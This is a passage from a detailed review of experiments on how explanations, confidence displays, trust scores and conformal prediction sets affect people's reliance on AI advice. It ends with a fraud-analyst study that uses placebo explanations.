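On the logic questions, students who saw the AI's answer with a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Always following the AI would have been right 60% of the time. The explanation made students agree more often with the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and find the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). Explanations by human experts helped much less, raising overall accuracy to 55.5%. By contrast, written arguments did not significantly improve accuracy in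 the earlier law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

The paper's best-known claim is about the visual puzzles. According to the first version, explanations from a language model "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. Students who saw these explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while students who saw the probability the model gave to each option corrected 37.5%. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, so these are 13 and 30 corrections out of 80.

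The first version reported a highly significant difference, but its test covered six groups, apparently including students who had no AI and an automatic policy that the researchers calculated afterwards. It also gave the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery. The revised version finds no significant differences between the displays on the puzzles, although the p-value for error recovery was just above the usual threshold (p = 0.055). It no longer concludes that written explanations suppress error recovery, and says only that no kind of support was consistently best.

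Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare text with text, whereas they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. However, the two tasks also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. The probabilities were also a poor warning of errors on the logic questions, where the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

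If explanations help by giving people steps to check, the layout of those steps should matter, and people may not choose the best layout. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. They used only problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked 50 people to find it.

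Participants preferred the plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. A neat structure may make text look already checked. However, the planted errors came from only nine problems, and errors that researchers plant may be easier to find than those a model makes naturally.

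### Persuasion without persuasive wording

Marusich and colleagues tested whether asking for neutral language avoids these problems. They recruited 320 people online to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

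Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Compared with the prediction alone, only the neutral explanation significantly increased how often people followed the model. The somewhat persuasive text came close, and the extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and lower accuracy, and the results did not match either prediction.

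When shown only the prediction, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. They followed more wrong predictions when explanations were added, and in some cases this increase was larger than the increase for right ones. The dermatology experiment showed the same failure, and a neutral prompt did not prevent it here. Extremely persuasive text also slowed people down, even though timing began only after all the text had appeared.

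The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Unlike fraud analysts, participants also learned the correct answer after each decision. They could have learned from this feedback to distrust the explanations, so the effect might be larger without it.

An explanation can make people more confident in their answers without making those answers more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles and could revise their answers twice, first after seeing the AI's answer and then after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or text. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.61 out of 5 after the AI's answer to 3.81 after the explanation. A fraud analyst whose confidence rose in this way might be less likely to escalate a doubtful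 order.

### Sources, contradictions and provenance displays

Evidence from outside an explanation can give readers a reason to doubt it. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when they noticed contradictions in the replies.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

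Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Of the additions tested in these studies, sources come closest to what an interface needs, because they moved reliance in the right direction in both cases. They work only if people can check them easily and the links are good. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in AI search engines, and a study in which people rarely clicked the links.

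People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain because the contradictions occurred naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions might have been easier to get right for other reasons.

Readers can miss contradictions and skip links, so a program could do some of the checking and display the result. This is a provenance display, which shows how much evidence supports a piece of generated text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, propose a score D for a text T:

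D(T) = (1 − P) × tanh[(1/β) × Σ over claims c of (Σ over sources s of w(s, c))^λ]

The program splits the text into factual claims and searches the web for each one. The weight w(s, c) is the source's reputation, from 0.1 to 1, multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that the source contains. Cubing reduces the weight of weak matches, so a source that contains half the keywords gets an eighth of the full weight. The constants β = 5 and λ = 1.2 control how quickly evidence adds up, and the function tanh keeps the result below 1. The program finds P by having the language model answer the same question five times and calculating the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

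Suppose a text makes five claims, and each has one highly reputable source that fully matches it. The sum is 5, and dividing it by β gives 1, so the second factor is tanh(1) = 0.76. If three of the ten possible pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues tested the display on 81 people, but they set the scores by hand, giving every true summary a high score and every invented one zero. Participants who saw these scores rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the invented ones, but participants could not tell the two apart without any signal.

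The real score performed much worse. The researchers tested it on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of them false. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which would be 0.5 for a coin flip. The amount of supporting evidence alone had an AUC of 0.47, and the full score had an AUC of 0.54. A popular misconception can have plenty of matching web pages, some from reputable sites.

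The measure of contradictions did best, at 0.60, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The user study shows that people will follow a clear signal, and they will probably do so even if the signal is hardly better than chance.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers usually train language models to give correct answers or replies that people like. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained one to write explanations that lead readers to correct decisions. The task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post.

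The program never showed a verdict. It gave two to six cues, such as "Look for em dashes." The researchers trained it as follows:

1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who had read posts with cues from existing language models. These readers were right only 51.3% of the time.
2. They trained a simulator to predict the decision a person would make after seeing a given post x and explanation e.
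3. They had a language model write many sets of cues and rewarded it according to the simulator's predictions.

If y is the true author, human or AI, and S is the simulator's predicted probability that the reader chooses y, the reward is

r = log S(y | x, e)

The training process also applied small penalties for long explanations and for departing too far from the original model's writing.

Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to see the posts with no explanation or with one of six kinds. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% with no explanation, 63.8% with the new explanations, and between 51.2% and 55.2% with the other five kinds. One of those five came from a model the researchers had trained on people's preferences, so making explanations more appealing was not enough to produce the larger gain. In a similar test, people guessed the party of a member of the US Congress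 from a speech, and the figures were 61.7% with the new method and 50.7% with no explanation.

Real human decisions were important to this result. When a language model simulated the readers' decisions instead, the finished explanations led to only 55.2% accuracy. The simulated readers had been right 76.4% of the time with the original cues, far more often than real people, presumably because the model could already recognise AI writing. A simulated user can therefore make an explanation seem more useful than it will be to people.

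The gain came largely from changing which kind of author the cues suggested. For AI-written posts, ordinary explanations usually pointed to features that readers associate with human authors, such as informal emotion. The new explanations pointed to AI authorship 81.4% of the time. They may have taught readers what to notice, but they may also have indirectly revealed the model's verdict. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

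## Signals that a prediction should not be trusted

An explanation gives reasons for a prediction, and the reader has to judge from them whether the prediction is right. A program can also estimate how reliable the prediction is and show the reader that estimate. The estimate may come from the model's own probabilities or from comparing the case with past cases whose outcomes are known.

### What a score of 0.8 should mean

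A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the usual definition. For every probability b, among the cases where the model gives a category probability b, that category is the true one in a share b of them:

P(Y = y | p(y) = b) = b

If a fraud model is calibrated, 80% of the orders it scores at 0.8 are fraudulent. With two categories, the model's confidence in its prediction is the larger of the two probabilities, so a fraud probability of 0.1 means 90% confidence that the order is legitimate.

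Many models are not calibrated. Neural networks produce positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities, but these often overstate how likely the model is to be right. Developers correct them using cases held back from training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never slopes downwards.

Calibration can fail when the data change. Suppose the orders scored 0.8 include four frauds for every honest order. A gift promotion then doubles the number of honest orders of every kind, while the number of frauds stays the same. Orders scored 0.8 now include four frauds for every two honest orders, so their chance of fraud is 67%, but the screen still shows 0.8.

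A calibrated score can also be useless. If 20% of orders in a queue are fraudulent and the model gives every order a probability of 0.2, it is perfectly calibrated but does not help the analyst choose between them.

Even a good probability doesn't say what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, address this for analysts who review computer-security alerts. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C_miss the cost of ignoring an attack and C_false the cost of investigating a harmless alert. Ignoring the alert costs p × C_miss on average, and investigating it costs (1 − p) × C_false. The two are equal at

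t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when the probability of an attack exceeds a threshold, t, of 1/11, or about 0.09. An alert that is 85% likely to be harmless is still worth investigating, because it has a 15% chance of being an attack. The proposed screen shows the calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on t.

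Uncertainty labels can mislead when they ignore the decision threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir mark alerts as highly uncertain when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, so an alert at 0.09, where the decision is closest, is labelled "low uncertainty". Their safety rule of investigating every highly uncertain alert changes nothing with these costs, because those alerts are far above the threshold and would be investigated anyway. The large savings they report come from a simulation that assumed how analysts would react to each screen.

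### Handing over uncertain cases

In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective error is the share of those decisions it gets wrong.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. It hands over the 200 cases where it is least confident, and these contain 60 of the errors. Coverage is 80%, and the model makes 40 errors in the remaining 800 cases, so its selective error is 5% instead of 10%. Handing over 200 cases at random would leave the error rate at about 10%.

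The merchant's gain depends on how accurately people review the 200 cases. If the reviewers get 30 wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 70. If they get 60 wrong, total errors stay at 100 and the merchant has paid for 200 reviews without reducing them.

The online merchant's queue already works roughly this way, since analysts see only the middle-scoring orders. The weakness is that nobody reviews the orders the model decides on its own, which include the 40 remaining errors. If thieves change their methods, the model may go on making confident decisions while more of them are wrong, and the review queue might not grow.

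### The trust score

Selective prediction works only if the model's confidence ranks cases correctly, with the likeliest errors at the bottom. Calibration usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't repair a bad one. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed ranking predictions by comparison with past cases instead. Their "trust score" is a property of a prediction and has nothing to do with how much a person trusts it. A program computes it as follows:

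1. In each category, it discards a fraction of the training cases that lie furthest from their neighbours, since these may be oddities.
2. It measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case in the predicted category.
3. It measures the distance to the nearest remaining case in any other category, and divides this by the first distance.

trust score = (distance to the nearest other category) / (distance to the predicted category)

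Suppose a model predicts that a camera order is fraudulent. If the nearest past fraud is 2 units away and the nearest honest order is 6 units away, the score is 6/2 = 3, which supports the prediction. If the nearest honest order is instead 1 unit away, the score is 1/2 = 0.5, and an interface could warn the analyst that the order looks more like an honest one.

On five standard datasets with fairly few inputs, the trust score was better than the model's own confidence at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, where each case has thousands of inputs, there was little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues suggest showing the score to users, but they tested it only on datasets, not with users.

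"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" defines a trust score as the distance from an input to the nearest other category divided by its distance to the predicted category. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the likeliest category given the inputs. But the best possible classifier also makes mistakes. If 30% of a shop's orders with certain details are fraudulent, it labels all of them honest, and no trust score can pick out the 30%. The score also can't distinguish an order unlike anything the shop has seen from an ordinary borderline case, because the unfamiliar order is far from both categories and its ratio is also close to 1.

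### Conformal prediction sets

When there are many categories, an interface can show a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. This rate is also called coverage, but the term has a different meaning in selective prediction.

Suppose a clinic has a model for diagnosing skin conditions and 99 photographs with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. The program then does the following:

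1. For each photograph, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
3. For a new photograph, it does the same subtraction for every possible diagnosis and keeps those with results no larger than the threshold.

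If the 90th result is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for an ordinary mole and 0.10 for a wart has the set "melanoma, mole". With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest result, where the brackets mean round up.

The rule works because the new photograph is one more draw from the same source as the others. The result for its true diagnosis is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when placed among the other results. That gives it a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets, but it may not hold if the clinic gets a new camera or starts seeing different patients.

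The 90% coverage of conformal prediction sets is an average over cases. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, imagine a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and hard in 10%. Sets could meet the 90% target by always containing the right answer for the easy patients and never for the hard ones, who are the patients the doctor needs help with. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can promise 90% coverage for each case. Hullman and colleagues found published work that nevertheless described conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

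The coverage guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases that the clinic might have drawn. With only 99 calibration cases, the system's actual coverage could easily be 87% or 93%.

A program can use the size of a conformal set to decide when to abstain, an approach *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) examines for medical language models. With only two categories, the set can do little else, since one containing both "fraud" and "honest" only means that the model is unsure. According to *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, large sets mainly reflect ambiguous inputs rather than gaps in what the model has learned. A model can therefore return a single confident answer for a kind of case it has never seen.

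### How people respond to displayed confidence

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, phrased as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

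People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. The display changed when people relied on the AI, as its designers hoped, but it did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so relying on their own judgment did not help when it was unsure. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

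A second experiment replaced the confidence figure with SHAP bars, and people were no more selective about when they switched than those who saw only the prediction. Only nine people saw the bars, so this is weak evidence by itself, but *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, while detailed explanations left their reliance about the same.

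Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that, in breast cancer diagnosis, displaying low confidence made participants agree with the AI less and take longer. Displaying high confidence slightly lowered their performance, probably because they checked less.

People also have trouble noticing when the confidence figure is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers changed only the confidence it displayed:

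| Average displayed confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the display reduced the benefit to people by about 40%. Only about a quarter of those who saw the wrong figures noticed the error.

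In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but people also trusted the AI's predictions less, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its good advice. Participants' final results did not significantly improve. They seem to have responded to the warning by discounting the AI altogether, when they only needed to adjust its confidence score. Correcting the score before anyone sees it is safer.

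*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its predictions. At work, however, accuracy can be slow to observe. A fraud analyst, for example, may wait months to learn which predictions were right.

Displayed confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In a randomized experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence moved towards the AI's, and the effect continued after they stopped using the AI. This made most participants' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were also slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was higher. Explaining the AI's uncertainty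 changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Choosing from a set of answers

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants worked alone, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

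In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers (59.1% versus 55.4% on the emotions task). The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. Conformal sets did not consistently save time.

No group saw the model's single best answer. On the emotions task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, well above the accuracy of people who used the sets. The model alone was also more accurate than they were at classifying names. People with the sets tended to do worse than people working alone on some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

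Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included the missing comparison. They had 600 people label pictures from 1,000 categories, with most of the pictures distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost. On easy distorted pictures, people did best with the model's top answer and its confidence score (89.6% right) and worst with a conformal set (79.5%). On hard ones, the order changed:

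| Hard distorted pictures | No prediction | Top answer with score | Top ten with scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The model's top answer was almost always wrong on these hard, distorted pictures, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw nothing. With the larger conformal sets, people did about as well as they did alone, so showing 91 labels had little use. The test also somewhat favored conformal sets, because they contained the right label for 90% of the pictures used, while the researchers found that about 80% was more typical for distorted pictures.

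Some systems require people to choose from the model's set of possible answers. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite an experiment in which this improved accuracy when the model was well calibrated. But a person who knows the right answer can't give it if the set leaves it out, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites research on this kind of harm.

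### Teaching people where a model fails

An organisation can teach people in advance which kinds of case the model gets wrong, instead of marking each doubtful prediction. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an algorithm for choosing the teaching examples. At each step, it looks for the example, together with a surrounding group of similar cases, that would most improve a simulated learner's decisions about when to use the AI. It stops when it has enough examples.

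A trainee first answers an example alone and learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. She then sees two contrasting cases and some typical words from the group, and writes down a rule such as "the AI is bad at football questions".

Mozannar and colleagues asked 150 crowd workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One group first studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm, another studied examples chosen with LIME, and a third received no training. The trained groups could not see the AI's answer when deciding whether to use it, but the untrained group could. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct answer.

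The group trained with the algorithm's lessons scored 58.2 and the untrained group 57.6, which is no real difference. The trained group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The half of the trained group who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. This may show that the lessons work when people understand them, or only that more careful workers both write better rules and answer better. With LIME, only 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules.

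The AI was also unusually easy to learn about, because the researchers had made it always right on some topics and always wrong on others. They had first examined a real model and found only a few small regions where it failed. A real fraud model might have no weakness that can be described in a sentence.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) used an algorithm to find and describe groups of cases where people should rely on the AI more or less. Training people with these descriptions improved their accuracy at spotting traffic lights in pictures. It had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, which people with the AI's help answered correctly about 75% of the time with or without training.

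*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people could predict a language model's mistakes on exam questions after learning about its weaknesses. Their predictions improved in ten subjects and got worse in four, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether a new question fits a described weakness.

### Errors made with high confidence

Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 orders a fraud probability of 0.98. About two of them are legitimate, but the score doesn't distinguish those two from the rest. Selective prediction won't send them to reviewers because their scores are high, and the conformal set for each will probably contain only "fraud".

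Kaur and colleagues found that when image classifiers were wrong, the more confident they had been, the more likely their conformal sets were to miss the right answer. To reduce this, they set the threshold using both the classifier's confidence and its trust score, so that a confident prediction gets a larger set if similar past cases belong to another category. This generally made coverage more even, including across skin types in photographs of skin conditions, but it helps only when the category of those past cases differs from the model's prediction.

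If an honest customer mistypes a postcode and the order then looks exactly like a theft, similar past cases will support the model's prediction. Every signal described here relies on the same incorrect postcode. An explanation does too, but it might lead an analyst to the typing error by highlighting the distance between the addresses.

The merchant's system automatically rejects the orders with the highest scores, so analysts don't see them. Analysts could use explanations to catch these errors only if the merchant also sent them a sample of the orders that the model was surest about.

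## A fraud-review experiment repeated under working conditions

The online merchant from the camera-order example has taken part in two experiments on explanations, both with the same three professional fraud analysts, the same production model and real past orders. The first, in 2021, simplified the analysts' job, and explanations seemed to help a little. The second restored most of the parts of the job that the first had left out, and the benefit disappeared.

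### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared five screens. One showed only the details of the order, and another added the model's fraud score. The other three showed the details, the score and an explanation listing the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models.

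The analysts reviewed 1,300 orders with scores in the range that normally goes to human review. They saw 200 with details only, then 200 with the score, then 300 with each kind of explanation. They had to accept or reject every order. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

| Screen | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders rejected | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
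| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score saved about 15 seconds per order but reduced the analysts' accuracy to roughly chance. Both changes were significant at the researchers' chosen 10% level, though the drop in accuracy only narrowly so (p = 0.08). With explanations, accuracy recovered by 6 to 9 points but stayed below what the analysts achieved with the details alone. Jesus and colleagues call this a slight improvement over the score and say it was not statistically significant. The paper on the repeat experiment mistakenly describes it as significant.

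The artificial fraud rate affects even the ranking of the screens. In the merchant's real queue, only about 15% of orders are fraudulent. If the analysts caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of honest orders there, their accuracy would be about 77% with details only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would move from second place to first, but all three screens would be less accurate than approving every order, which would be right 85% of the time.

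A 50% fraud rate can also make the score misleading. An order that a calibrated model gives a 15% chance of fraud in the real queue has a 50% chance in the researchers' queue, but the screen still shows 15%. The analysts approved about three quarters of the orders or more on every screen, as if they were still in their usual queue. This may partly explain why the score did so much harm.

### What the repeat restored

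Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with some of the 2021 researchers and returned to the same merchant and analysts. They used orders the analysts had not seen before and kept the fraud rate at its natural 15%. Analysts could again escalate doubtful orders. The researchers replaced plain accuracy with a measure based on money and increased the sample to 500 orders per screen.

Two new screens showed explanations that should have been useless. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. For every screen, the analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and the quality of the information. In 2021, they had rated only the explanations, so there were no ratings of the score alone for comparison.

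### Percent Dollar Regret

The money-based measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the revenue that the analysts' mistakes lose, as a share of what the merchant would have earned with no mistakes:

PDR = Σ [(β + δλ) × value of each honest order rejected + α × value of each fraud approved] / Σ [(1 + λ) × value of each honest order]

The merchant expects an honest customer's future business to be worth λ = 3 times the current order, so each dollar of honest orders is worth 1 + 3 = 4 dollars. A rejected customer might pay another way, so the chance of losing the sale is β = 0.5, and the chance of losing the customer for good is δ = 0.1. Rejecting a dollar of honest orders therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 dollars.

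Approving a dollar of fraud costs α = 3 dollars, which includes the immediate loss and the risk of attracting more thieves or incurring penalties for a high fraud rate. The researchers based these values on the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts, and found that their conclusions held when they varied them.

For example, suppose a queue has 85 honest and 15 fraudulent orders, all worth $100. The honest orders are worth 85 × $100 × 4 = $34,000 to the merchant. Three ways of reviewing the queue give these results:

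| | Stricter analyst | More lenient analyst | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest orders rejected | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Frauds approved | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Loss | $800 + $2,400 = $3,200 | $320 + $3,300 = $3,620 | $4,500 |
| PDR | 9.4% | 10.6% | 13.2% |

The stricter analyst makes more mistakes but loses less money. With these costs, rejecting an order makes sense once its chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%. An analyst who tries to be right as often as possible would reject it only above 50%.

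The paper gives the fraud weight as α = −3, but the formula requires a positive number. With −3, every approved fraud would count as a gain, and the stricter analyst's regret would be −4.7%. The published results fit +3. With that weight, if all orders had the same value, the error rates reported for the score-only screen would give a PDR of about 9.1%, close to the paper's 8.9%.

### Slower and more confident

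| Screen | PDR | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
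| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts more accurate this time (p = 0.03), whereas in 2021 it had made them less accurate. They rejected fewer honest customers but caught about the same share of thieves, so dollar regret did not fall appreciably. The score's clearest benefit was saving 28 seconds per decision (p = 0.0001).

Most of that saving came from escalating fewer orders. The times include an assumed ten minutes of a senior analyst's work for each escalated order, which adds about 35 seconds to the average with details only and 13 seconds with the score. Without this allowance, the score saved about 6 seconds.

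No explanation significantly changed dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per decision (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter added 14 (p = 0.03). LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret of any screen, but neither differed significantly from the result with the score alone.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with details only and 24% with the score, and explanations raised this share by more than 10 further points (p < 0.001). They also rated the quality of the information highly about 10 points more often with explanations than with the score alone, though the evidence for this difference was weaker (p < 0.06).

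In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to direct them to the relevant details, whereas the bars had given them something extra to read.

### Placebo explanations

The random and irrelevant screens work like placebos in a drug trial because they show explanations that look like reasons but contain no useful information. If people do better with a real explanation than with the score alone, the improvement may come from its content or merely from having an explanation on the screen. Comparing real explanations with placebos helps to separate these two effects.

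The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a mock diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who read that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm" and four of the ten who read a real reason. Trust ratings were also similar for the empty and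 real explanations. Groups of ten are too small to show that the two had equal effects, but the result supports the researchers' advice to compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation.

The fraud analysts were harder to fool. They were less confident with random or irrelevant explanations than with real ones, and they rated the information on those screens as worse than on the score-only screen, even though the details and score were the same. The rise in confidence with real explanations therefore probably came from their content. That content seemed relevant to the analysts, but it did not make their decisions measurably better than random features did.

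A placebo comparison can also show that an explanation works. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits and then took a test without help. During practice, some received informative explanations, some received empty ones as placebos and some received none. People were equally satisfied with the informative and empty explanations, but the informative group made smaller errors in the test than the placebo group and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving chess puzzles also scored higher with useful explanations than with placebos and were about equally satisfied with both.

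Researchers have begun to apply placebo controls to text written by language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added well-written explanations to forecasts of a household's energy use. Accuracy did not improve on any of five tasks. Readers' confidence rose, but the placebo test indicated that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the test still needs to be repeated with people.

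### Three analysts and a fixed order

The repeated experiment is closer to real work than almost any other test of attributions, but it had only three participants. The slowdowns with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter remained after Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts and for the value of each order. One unusually slow person is therefore unlikely to have caused them, though other fraud teams might still react differently.

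The analysts also saw the screens in a fixed order: details only, then the score, then the explanations one kind at a time, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the random and irrelevant ones. By the end, as the researchers acknowledge, the analysts had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations. The effect of each screen is therefore mixed with the effects of practice and boredom. Rotating the order between analysts would have helped to prevent this.

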